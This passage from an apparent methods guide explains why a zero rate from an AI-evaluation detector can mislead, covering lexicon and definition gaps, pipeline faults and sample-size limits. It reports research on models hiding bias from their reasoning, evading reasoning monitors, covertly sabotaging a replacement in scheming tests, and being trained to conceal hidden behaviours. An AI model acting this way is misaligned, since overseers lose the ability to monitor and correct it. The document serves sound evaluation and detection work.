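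Summaries can also contain things that the original does not. In the same task, the judge classified some summaries, but no raw texts, as admitting that the donation had influenced the estimate. The researchers think that summaries sometimes add a connection between the threshold and the estimate. For example, they say a summary might read "still below the 31M threshold, so I need to reconsider my assumptions", where the raw reasoning would probably not link the two so explicitly. A rule that searched summaries for admissions would therefore miss some of what the model wrote and flag some admissions that the model never made.

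### Behaviour that leaves no words

Sometimes even the complete, raw reasoning contains no wording for a detector to match. In another of Betley and colleagues' tasks, a user shows the model a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that any company will reach human-level general AI with this technology. Claude models gave more favourable estimates when the tweet tagged Anthropic, which makes them, than when it tagged a competitor. Their reasoning almost never mentioned a possible bias, in raw or summarised form. A detector that looks for admissions of bias would therefore report a rate near zero, even with more phrases added to its list.

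The researchers found the effect by comparing answers to prompts that differed only in the company's name. It was visible only in the distribution of many answers. A word list can measure how often the model admits to such a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour happens.

The words that do appear can mislead. In the task with the donation, the raw reasoning nearly always contained a promise to be honest or to ignore the threshold. One text included the words "I should be careful not to let the bet framing bias me" and then settled on an estimate on the side that triggered the good donation. One such estimate doesn't prove bias, but over many runs the estimates leaned that way. A word list containing "bias" would flag this text, and a hurried labeller might count it as an admission.

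Training can also remove the words that a word list would match. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may keep taking them without mentioning them. Mentions become rarer in either case, so a drop in mentions doesn't show that the model takes fewer shortcuts.

As an invented example, suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty and discusses 90 of them, then takes 60 after the penalty and discusses 36. If a detector catches every open discussion, its recall for shortcuts would drop from 0.90 to 0.60. The flagged rate would fall by 60%, although shortcuts fell by only 40%, and unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 10 to 24. The lexicon would not have changed, so rerunning the old tests of its phrases would not reveal the problem.

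At least one developer has a policy meant to prevent this. In its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google states that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can keep monitoring the model's reasoning. In thezvi's summary of the results, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks.

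A model may need to write out its steps to complete a hard task, which gives some reason to expect that models will keep reasoning in words, at least on such tasks. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026), points out that this argument shows the relevant information must be somewhere in the reasoning, but not that people can understand it. For a word list to detect the information, it must also appear in phrases that the list's author thought to include.

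## What a rate of zero can mean

When a detector flags nothing, precision is undefined because there are no flags to check. Recall is zero if any of the outputs show the behaviour and undefined if none do, but the flagged rate is 0.0% in both cases. A rate of zero has six common explanations, and each predicts something different that a reader can look for.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Check |
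|---|---|---|
| Real absence | The detector flags known cases, and the unflagged outputs contain none | Read unflagged outputs |
| Too few outputs | Flags start to appear as the sample grows | Calculate the highest rate that the sample could have missed |
| Rounding | The count of flags is above zero | Look up the count |
| Lexicon gap | Some outputs show the behaviour in words that the lexicon lacks | Run the detector on known cases with varied wording |
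| Definition gap | Every label is right by the detector's definition, but the outputs contain something else that matters to the reader | Compare the definition with the question, then read outputs |
| Pipeline fault | The rule matches a known case, but the final count stays at zero | Send a known case through the whole pipeline, and compare the number of outputs with the number of verdicts |

A rate of zero can have several explanations at once. Looking up the count and reading ten complete outputs are sensible first steps because they take little effort. Reading ten outputs will usually reveal a common behaviour that the detector misses, but not a rare one. If 2% of outputs show the behaviour, a random sample of ten will contain no cases 82% of the time.

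Real absence of the behaviour is the hardest cause of a zero rate to establish, because the evidence for it comes mostly from ruling out other causes. *What Would Falsify It?* did this for a rate close to zero by screening every explanation its detector had not flagged.

A rate can also become zero after review. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, automatic checkers raised 31 findings in 168 sets of code changes. The author read all 31 without knowing which experimental group they came from, and judged every one a false alarm. The corrected count is zero, but precision is still defined, at 0 out of 31, with a Wilson interval from 0 to 0.11. The false alarms show that the checkers ran and that their findings were counted, but not that the checkers would detect a real defect.

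### Rounding and small samples

With one decimal place, any rate below 0.05% appears as 0.0%, so four flags in 10,000 outputs disappear. In whole percentages, 49 flags disappear.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured how often six open models reveal in their output that they think they are being tested. A judge model scored 3,000 outputs from each on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). For five of the models, between two and six outputs scored 3, or 0.07% to 0.20%. Rounded to whole percentages, all five rates would be 0%. Heidari and colleagues report two decimals, so even one output would appear as 0.03%. The 0.00% they report for a score of 2, "explicit awareness", in the same five models therefore means that no outputs received that score. These models may still have shown explicit awareness, since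 the judge presumably gave the strongest cases a 3.

If the count really is zero, the sample size limits how high the flagged rate could be. Suppose that in the long run the detector flags a fraction q of outputs. The chance that it flags none of n independent outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest q that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time, set

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

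**q ≈ 3/n.**

By the rule of three, if none of n outputs is flagged, the 95% upper limit for the flagged rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 outputs. The approximation is close for samples of more than about 30. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an exact limit of 0.57% for no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and the rule gives 0.58%. The Wilson interval has a higher upper limit, 3.7% instead of 3% for no flags in 100 outputs, mostly because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.

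The rule assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 outputs from 100 prompts carry less information than 1,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts. A standard correction, which Kaur applies to safety tests, divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 outputs count as about 526 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.30% to 0.57%. The correction is approximate, and it needs a value of ρ from another source because ρ can't be estimated from outputs that all scored zero.

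The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. A model that never shows a behaviour on 1,000 school mathematics problems may still show it often in conversations about medical treatment.

### From a limit on flags to a limit on the behaviour

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the flagged rate, not on the prevalence. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long, but the rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

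For a detector, thoroughness is recall. A randomly chosen output shows the behaviour and gets a flag with probability prevalence × recall. If false positives are negligible, this product is the flagged rate, so it can be at most about 3/n. Dividing by recall gives

**prevalence ≤ 3 / (n × recall).**

The limit also holds for a detector that sometimes produces false positives. They could only have added flags, and there were none.

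| Recall | Upper limit on prevalence after no flags in 1,000 outputs | Chance of no flags in 500 outputs if the prevalence is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 61% |
| 0 | No limit | 100% |

A recall of 0.05 is plausible, since Glass and Miron's thirteen-phrase list did little better. Such a list could flag none of 1,000 outputs even if the model showed the behaviour in one output out of twenty.

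Recall is usually estimated from a sample too, so it is safer to use the lower end of its interval. The detector in the earlier example caught five of six real cases, a recall of 0.83 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. If it flags none of 1,000 outputs, the upper limit on prevalence is 0.36% using a recall of 0.83, and 0.68% using 0.44. Because both the recall and the flagged rate are uncertain, the confidence in that second limit can be slightly below 95%. If nobody has measured recall on similar outputs, it could be zero, and then the result puts no upper limit on prevalence.

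The last column of the table shows when a zero is informative. Suppose that 2% of outputs show the behaviour and the detector has a recall of 0.5. Each output then has a 1% chance of being correctly flagged, and if there are no false positives, the chance of no flags in 500 outputs is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If the behaviour is absent, a zero is certain. A zero is therefore about 150 times as likely if the behaviour is absent as at a prevalence of 2%, which is strong evidence against that prevalence. With a recall of 0.05, the chance of no flags is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. A zero is then only 1.6 times as likely if the behaviour is absent, so someone who already suspected a prevalence of 2% has little reason to change their mind.

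Veterinary epidemiologists use this calculation to decide whether a country can claim to be free of a cattle infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain the method. The epidemiologists choose a design prevalence, a low level that the infection would be expected to reach if it were present. They then calculate the chance that tests on n animals would produce at least one positive:

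1 − (1 − prevalence × sensitivity)ⁿ.

If 2% of animals have a disease and a test has a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of detecting at least one case in a random sample of 500 animals is 99.3%. Epidemiologists can usually treat specificity as perfect because they investigate every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it.

Distinguishing a low rate from an even lower one takes more evidence than distinguishing a low rate from zero. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely for the safer model. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur's rates are those the scoring rule would register, so low recall has the same effect as rare harm. A scorer with a recall of 0.1 would register true rates of 1% and 0.5% as 0.1% and 0.05%, and a clean result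 would then provide little evidence about which model was tested.

Kaur therefore argues that a clean result is evidence of unknown strength until someone has run the same test on a positive control. For a test of a whole model, the control is a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the test detects them.

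Low recall can also produce a zero in a small study that contains several real cases. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a pattern meant to detect when an agent asked a person for confirmation flagged only 7 of the 28 cases that the author eventually verified. In a smaller study with five such cases, a pattern with that recall would miss all five about 24% of the time.

### Agents that were not on the list

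In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested several ways to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. One was a signature detector, which flags a running program if its file name is on a list of known AI tools. They started 12 synthetic agents, mostly scripts run by general-purpose software such as Python, and it flagged none. They report its precision as "n/a" and its recall as 0.00, with an interval up to 0.26.

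The same detector found the commercial AI tools running on the workstation, and its flags reached the results, so a pipeline fault is unlikely. It missed the 12 agents because its list contained none of their file names, which is a lexicon gap.

Canale and Soulis could tell that the zero was wrong only because they had started the agents themselves. On an employee's laptop, the detector would give the same result for a home-made agent as for no agent. Canale and Soulis recommend that every report state what the detector could not observe.

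### Open objections that the detector did not count

A definition gap is harder to notice than a lexicon gap, because the detector may label every output correctly. A team that spent several weeks testing language models for scheming described such a case in July 2026. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the model is supposed to do, while appearing to comply. In each run, a model read a memo about whether it was being evaluated or in real use, then worked as an agent in an isolated computer environment for up to 20 turns.

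In one scenario, the model was defending computer systems and learned that its operators planned to turn it into a tool for attacking them. The detector counted covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging the replacement. A model might object to the plan because the model would lose its goal or because the new system would do harm, so the scenario had four conditions meant to separate these reasons. The table shows the results for one model, Minimax-M3. The response rate includes open objections as well as covert actions.

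| Condition | Model's own goal under threat | Harm to the world | Flagged by the covert-action detector | Any response | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 8% | 90% | 49 |
| B | Yes | No | 3% | 62% | 37 |
| C | No | Yes | 0% | 79% | 33 |
| D (control) | No | No | 0% | 5% | 55 |

The detector's rate was 0% in both condition C and the control condition. In condition C, where the model kept its goal but its operators were about to deploy a harmful successor alongside it, Minimax-M3 responded in 79% of runs. Nearly all of its responses were open, such as writing its concerns into its report and recommending against deployment. In the control condition, where there was nothing to object to, it responded in about 5% of runs. The team had seen only the detector's rates, so they had concluded that this model did not react and had been about to drop it from the study.

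The error was also large for Claude Opus 4.6. In condition C, the detector flagged 12% of the model's 60 runs, but the model responded in all of them, usually by objecting openly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which mostly acted in secret, the detector's rate was close to the full response rate. A comparison based on the detector alone would therefore have made the models that object openly look indifferent to harm.

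The detector was right about Minimax-M3 by its own definition. Someone who wants to know whether the model secretly sabotages a harmful successor can use the 0%, although with only 33 runs the true rate could be as high as 9%. The mistake was to treat the rate of covert action as a measure of whether the model reacted at all, and adding more patterns for covert sabotage would not have corrected it.

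The response rates come from a second classifier, which sorted 1,005 runs into covert response, open response and no response. The team tested it on 35 held-out transcripts that one person had labelled without seeing the classifier's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on all 35. Only nine of those transcripts were open responses, so the Wilson interval for the classifier's recall on open responses runs from 0.70 to 1.00. Even if recall were 0.70, the difference between conditions C and D would still be large.

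The same project also produced a false alarm. OpenAI's o1 appeared to take a forbidden action much more often when it believed that nobody was watching. The two rates differed by 0.40, which was the strongest sign of scheming in the project. In some scenarios, however, the file where the model was supposed to write a ranking started out empty. On the first turn, when the model could only read, the scoring code treated the empty file as missing required items and recorded a covert violation. A violation on any turn flagged the whole run, regardless of what the model did later. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the correction, o1's difference was 0.00, and the team withdrew the finding.

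The corrected difference between watched and unwatched behaviour was close to zero for almost every model. This result has better support because a colleague got the same result with a separate set of three models, and a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and LASR reported rates near zero in similar tests, with one model reaching 3% in one scenario. The agreement makes it likely that these models rarely scheme in these scenarios, though all the tests could miss a kind of scheming that none of the researchers had defined.

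The team says that reading ten transcripts beforehand would have exposed both detector errors. That is probably true, because the errors were very common in the affected runs.

Heidari and colleagues' results contain another definition gap. Their judge looked for signs of awareness in what the models wrote, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The researchers also told it to give the lower score in unclear cases, which would have reduced its recall. They then measured the models' internal activity with a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how closely the activity it causes matches a chosen direction. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary user prompts better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time.

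The probe does not prove that the models recognised the tests, because the two kinds of prompt came from different collections and the probe may have picked up differences in style or subject. But when the researchers pushed some of the models' internal activity towards the test side of the probe, the models wrote more about being tested, which suggests that the probe's direction is related to awareness of being tested. The near-zero rate therefore measures only how often the models mention a test.

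### Flags lost on the way to the total

A fault in the code can produce a rate of zero even when the outputs contain what the researchers want to count. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, retrained a small model to classify entries in security logs. The scoring code searched the model's answers for a field called "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The code ignored capitalization but required the underscore, so it found no threat classifications in 50 answers and reported an accuracy of 0.0% without raising an error. A more tolerant version of the code gave an accuracy of 76% on the same answers.

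A second field helped to locate the fault. The model wrote "Severity" in a form that both versions could read, and its severity accuracy was 58% with either. If the model had stopped working or the file of answers had been empty, the severity score would have collapsed too. It therefore helps to extract from every output a field whose score should never be zero, and to check that score.

Flags can also be missing because the code reads the wrong record. In part of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a filter blocked requests that the coding agents were not supposed to make. The main results came from a mock server's log, but blocked requests never reached that server, and the scoring code did not count the filter's log. The author later checked the records of each run and found five attempts in 90 runs. The filter had stopped all five, so none appeared in the server's log.

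A rate of zero can leave out outputs that were never scored. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which tested a Brazilian language model, found that the judge model refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer. The pipeline averaged the other four, and the original report didn't show that the average covered only four questions. In a detector, the same fault could remove the outputs most likely to show a harmful behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found faults in its own scoring and formatting code by reading the exact text that the models received and comparing how many usable answers remained in each test.

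A plausible explanation for missing results still needs a test. Canale and Soulis's main detector uses a Windows record of recently visited internet addresses, and an early scan found almost nothing there. They assumed the scan lacked permissions, until a scan with administrator rights also found nothing. The problem was that their code used the wrong key to look up entries.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a rate of zero caused by both a pipeline fault and a definition gap. The study tested an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge model scores each test conversation, and an automatic quality gate decides whether it passes. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects. The upper limit of 3.7% for 0 out of 100 applies only to how often the gate fails a conversation.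 The gate's recall was 0 out of 23, with an upper limit of 14%.

The judge's records contained much of the necessary information. The gate failed none of the 220 conversations in one set, but the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice, which is meant to cover the agent's tone.

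Better headings would not have changed the gate's verdicts, because the gate did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, every time because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge noted a problem. A test that made the agent crash would have shown the gate working correctly. A useful positive control would be a conversation in which the agent responds normally and gets the order wrong.

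The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one product and the test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult situations. People also did not check whether the judge's 114 notes were right. The 23 defects are probably an undercount. When two people independently labelled 80 other conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those cases, one person had missed a real defect.

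Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate flags nothing, human labels are needed to put an upper limit on the true defect rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard formula for correcting a rate for a detector's known errors, does not help because it cannot give a positive rate when there are no flags. Zhang and colleagues are right about this gate, because its recall may be zero. If human labels had shown that its recall was at least 0.3, 100 conversations without a flag would have limited the share of defective conversations to about 10%.

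## Testing the detector on known cases and extending its rules

When a detector returns a rate of zero, the first check is to run it on positive controls, which are outputs already known to show the behaviour. The controls should be in the same format as the study's outputs and go through the whole pipeline, so that the check covers parsing and counting as well as the rules. If the count is still zero, the study's zero is no evidence about the model. A count above zero shows that the pipeline works, at least for outputs worded like the controls.

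Even one known case can expose a bad detector. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write test suites for programming problems. A test suite runs a program and accepts or rejects it, so it is in effect a detector of correct programs. The suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs, depending on which model wrote them. The researchers then tried each suite on one program known to be correct, and discarded the suite if it rejected that program. Between 61% and 95% of the suites failed this check, and those that passed rejected about 5% or less of the other correct programs.

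The 5% figure was somewhat optimistic, because the correct programs and many of the suites came from Qwen models. On programs from other model families, the false rejection rate for suites by Qwen2.5-14B rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. A detector looks better than it is when the known cases resemble its own examples. A test also needs cases without the behaviour. A quarter of the Mistral-7B suites that passed the check accepted every program, right or wrong.

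### Where known cases come from

| Source of known cases | What a miss shows | What a catch leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by hand | The rules lack that wording | Whether the model ever uses it |
| Paraphrases by a language model | The rules lack a variant that the author may not have thought of | Whether the model under study uses such variants, and how often |
| Real outputs from other models | The rules miss wording that occurs in practice | Whether the model under study uses the same wording |
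| Outputs from a model trained to show the behaviour | The rules miss the behaviour as that model expresses it | Whether the behaviour reads the same when nobody trained it in |

Handwritten test sentences take minutes to write and help expose faults such as a missing word form or the wrong kind of apostrophe. But people who write both the lexicon and the test sentences tend to think of the same phrases for both, so high recall on those sentences means little. Paraphrases written by a language model depend less on the author's memory, if the prompt includes a definition of the behaviour but not the lexicon. Someone still has to check that each paraphrase shows the behaviour.

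Test cases can also leak into the detector. The prompt for the language model check in *FACTWASH* once listed exact phrases from the held-out examples, and the check scored 100% on those examples. Without the phrases, it scored 93%.

Real outputs from other models are better evidence, because a model produced the wording. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions with added hints that pointed to wrong answers. All three often switched to the hinted answer. Search patterns found acknowledgements of the hint in roughly half of Claude's cases, but almost never in ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Claude's outputs are a useful positive control because they show that the patterns can match and that the matches are recorded in the results, but the patterns could still miss acknowledgements in the wording that ChatGPT or Gemini would use. The study calls its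 detector a conservative lower bound, which is right as long as false positives are rare, but it gives no figure for how far below the true rate the bound might be.

Many refusal detectors already depend on another model's wording. garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses, has a detector whose keywords come from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The detector reports a hit when it finds no refusal, so each refusal in unfamiliar wording counts as a weakness in the model. garak also offers a newer classifier, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, that doesn't need exact phrases. But Goh and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on generic data may miss the way a particular application refuses.

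Agreement on a public test set has similar limits. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. WildGuard's agreement was 89.5% over the full set of responses, scored by majority label. The annotators were divided on some partly compliant responses, which WildGuard labelled as refusals. A test set of only clear refusals and clear answers would omit such cases.

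### Models trained to show a behaviour

A model trained to show the behaviour, like the reference models that Kaur recommends, can supply many known cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*, all made from Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Both kinds of model often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two further methods to train them not to confess. Applying every combination of these methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

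Not every output from such a model is a known case. Flattery appears in many responses, but a secret loyalty may appear only when a relevant topic comes up. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour by giving each model 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 10, and they counted a response as showing the behaviour if it scored at least 5. All the trained models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

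A detector's author could run the same scenarios, label the responses, and count how many of the real cases the detector flags. Suppose 40 of 50 responses show the behaviour and the detector flags 10 of those 40. Its recall on this model is 0.25, with a Wilson interval from 0.14 to 0.40. Running the original Llama on the same scenarios shows how often the detector flags responses from a model without the training. If it flags both models' responses at about the same rate, it is probably responding to something other than the behaviour.

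How a control model acquired its behaviour can affect the result. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model and guess its hidden behaviour. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. Their study tested investigation tools, but a lexicon could easily have the same problem. A Claude model wrote the demonstration conversations, so the models trained on them may have picked up some of Claude's phrasing. It is safer to test a detector on both document-trained and conversation-trained models.

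These models are also a poor control for a detector of admissions. They show the behaviour, but their developers trained them not to talk about it, so a zero from the detector could be correct.

### A test suite for hint admissions

A functional test suite is a small set of examples, each testing one thing that a detector should or should not do. The suite below tests a detector from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that looks for signs that a model acknowledged a misleading hint. When the hint is an authority's opinion, the detector searches for "professor", "expert" or "authority", ignoring capitals. In each test case, the prompt has said that a professor favours answer B. An admission is a statement that this influenced the answer. The ten test sentences are invented, except for the core of the fifth, which the paper gives as a paraphrase that its keyword list would miss.

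| | Test sentence | Admission? | Detector fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The professor favours B, so I will choose B. | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | I defer to the expert and pick B. | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | EXPERT OPINION SETTLES IT: B. | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The prof says B, and that convinces me. | Yes | **No** |
| 5 | The person who asked seems knowledgeable, so I trust their B. | Yes | **No** |
| 6 | I had C, but the remark in the question changed my mind. | Yes | **No** |
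| 7 | Someone that senior is rarely wrong, so B. | Yes | **No** |
| 8 | I ignored the professor's view and worked it out: B. | No | **Yes** |
| 9 | An expert witness would testify first, so B. | No | **Yes** |
| 10 | Both terms cancel, so B. | No | No |

The failures need different fixes. To catch sentence 4, the list needs the entry "prof", matched only as a whole word so that it doesn't also match "profit" and "profile". Sentences 5 to 7 share no distinctive word, and adding their exact phrases would catch little besides these three sentences. Sentence 9 uses a listed word in another sense, and an exception for "expert witness" would fix this.

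The flag on sentence 8 is correct if the study counts any mention of the hint, but wrong if it counts only admissions of influence. No small change to the word list will reliably separate the two. For example, an exception for "ignored" would miss the admission "I should not have ignored the professor's view, so B". Because word matching can count mere mentions as admissions, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used a judge model instructed to look for explicit statements of influence. The judge found only 31% of the admissions that humans had labelled, so a judge should be tested on the same suite as a word list.

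The detector caught three of the seven admissions, but 0.43 is not an estimate of its recall in a real study. Recall there depends on how often the model uses each kind of wording:

**recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,**

where w is the share of the model's real admissions that use a given kind of wording, and r is the detector's recall on that kind. For a fixed rule and a narrow kind of wording, r is usually close to 0 or 1, and a test suite can measure it. The suite contains no information about w. If nine admissions in ten name the professor or an expert, the recall is at least 0.90. If only one in ten does, it could be 0.10. Only real outputs from the model, including a sample of the unflagged ones, can show which is closer.

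Other outputs from the same model can sometimes serve as a control. *Lie to Me* (2026) used keyword matching on both the reasoning and the final answers of open models that had received hints. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found acknowledgements in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and 0.0% of the answers. The 93.0% makes it unlikely that the keyword list was broken, though it could be too high, since a model that only restated the question in its reasoning would repeat the word "professor". The zero is therefore good evidence that the answers rarely use the listed words, but weaker evidence that they never acknowledge the hint. Reading about twenty answers would help show whether they acknowledge it in other words.

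A test suite for refusals should include some that contain no refusal phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that Chinese models asked about politically sensitive subjects may change the topic, leave out information or repeat an official narrative. Its judge prompt lists twelve categories of refusal, which could serve as an outline for the suite. Running the suite automatically after every change to the rules also helps, since an exception added for one sentence can make the detector misclassify another.

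### How garak scores its detectors

garak tests some of its detectors on larger labelled sets. Its documentation, garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, defines a hit as a response that shows the failure the detector looks for and a pass as one that does not. The labels come partly from people and partly from language models. garak calculates precision and recall for the hits and combines them in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

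F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It ranks detectors by F1 and sorts them into five tiers, from "critical" (0.2 or less) to "excellent" (above 0.8).

F1 is convenient for ranking detectors, but it combines precision and recall, which readers need separately to interpret a rate. A detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.50 has an F1 of 0.66, as does one with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.95, and both fall in the "good" tier. If 2% of outputs show the behaviour and those values hold, the first detector will report a rate of about 1.1% and the second 3.8%. garak's results file gives precision and recall separately, and those are the figures to use.

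The file also gives a 95% interval for F1 when the labelled set has at least 50 responses. garak makes 10,000 artificial sets by drawing hits and passes at random from the real ones, with replacement, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores. This technique, called the bootstrap, works badly when the test set contains few hits. With 5 hits and 45 passes, a detector that labels all 50 correctly also scores 1.00 in every artificial set, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval for its recall, 5 out of 5, runs from 0.57 to 1.00.

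According to garak's documentation, a low score from a detector that looks for a fixed marker does not necessarily mean the detector is malfunctioning. One garak detector searches for the tag "DAN", which some prompts tell the model to put before its unrestricted answers. If a model gives the harmful answer without the tag, the detector works as designed but misses the failure. The documentation treats such misses as a guide to what the detector should cover next.

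### Why an author's own list is too short

The obvious way to extend a lexicon is to try to think of keywords it lacks. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well people do this. They asked 43 people, mostly undergraduates studying politics, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets.

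The median list had 8 words. The participants produced 149 different words in total, and 66% of them appeared on only one person's list. In a second task, about the Boston Marathon bombing, the median was 7 words and 59% appeared on only one list. No two people gave the same list. Yet nearly all the words were recognisably relevant once someone had suggested them, so the participants had failed to recall words they would have accepted if shown them.

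King and colleagues used each person's list to collect tweets about the bombing and then measured their average sentiment. The public mood appeared extremely negative with some lists and fairly positive with others. The phrases a model uses to refuse may be easier or harder to recall than topic words for tweets, but a researcher working alone on a refusal lexicon has no obvious advantage over those students.

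Language models also leave out many items when asked for a complete list. Chen and colleagues asked models to list every English word with a given meaning and compared the answers with WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms. Recall rose from 0.23 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.58 for the largest. In a separate experiment, pooling ten varied lists from the same model recovered at most 55% of the acceptable answers.

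Asking a model to review a list is also a poor way to find missing words, because the model has to think of them itself, whereas it can see a wrong word in the list. When the researchers planted wrong words in complete lists, two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of them. When they deleted correct words instead, the same models restored only 10% and 15%. The largest model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that had nothing missing.

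These experiments used direct answers without a reasoning stage. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 on a simpler task, picking out the words in a given list that fit a stated rule. The researchers did not repeat the synonym task with reasoning. That task is closer to listing ways to refuse, because no rule generates all the answers. Newer models may do better, and their suggestions are worth collecting either way, as long as nobody treats the list as complete.

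### Finding new terms in the data

Since people recognise terms better than they recall them, King and colleagues use a program to suggest terms from the texts. The program starts with a reference set of texts known to be relevant and a search set that may contain more relevant texts. It trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then finds the texts in the search set that the classifiers misclassify as reference texts. It ranks words by how well they separate those texts from the rest of the search set, and a person chooses terms from the ranking.

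On the bombing tweets, one run without human choices produced 145 words that had about the same recall as the 145 words from all 43 people, and higher precision. It also made mistakes that a person would catch, such as putting the bombers' surname on the list of irrelevant words.

For a detector, the reference set would be the confirmed flags, and the search set would be the unflagged outputs. The existing lexicon's words must first be removed from the reference texts, or the classifiers will learn only those words. King and colleagues removed their own search terms for the same reason. If the detector flags nothing, there are no confirmed flags, so the reference set has to come from positive controls. The method also works less well when real cases are rare. When only 1% of the search set was relevant, precision fell quickly after the first few words.

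*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) suggests a simpler method for refusals: collecting a small set of real ones and extracting the openings that occur often and predict refusal. That would suit a model with stock phrases, but it would miss refusals that begin with ordinary text. A judge model can also supply candidate phrases. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adding judges to a set of search patterns raised the share of outputs counted as acknowledging a hint from 74.4% to 82.6%. That is about 840 more of the 10,276 outputs, which can be searched for missing phrases after someone has checked that the judges were right.

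### Adding terms without fooling oneself

Whatever the source of the candidates, the lexicon needs a test on outputs that did not suggest them. *FACTWASH*'s forty added terms, which worked on the examples that inspired them and failed on new ones, show why. Its later searches of annotated documents followed a better procedure, which can be adapted to model outputs:

1. Label a set of outputs and split it in half. Keep all answers to the same prompt in the same half.
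2. Before looking at candidates, fix the rule for accepting one. *FACTWASH*'s minimums of ten matches and 60% correct are one option.
3. Search the first half for candidates and add those that pass.
4. Run the old and new lexicons on the second half, and compare both recall and precision.
5. Repeat with new candidates until recall on the second half stops rising.

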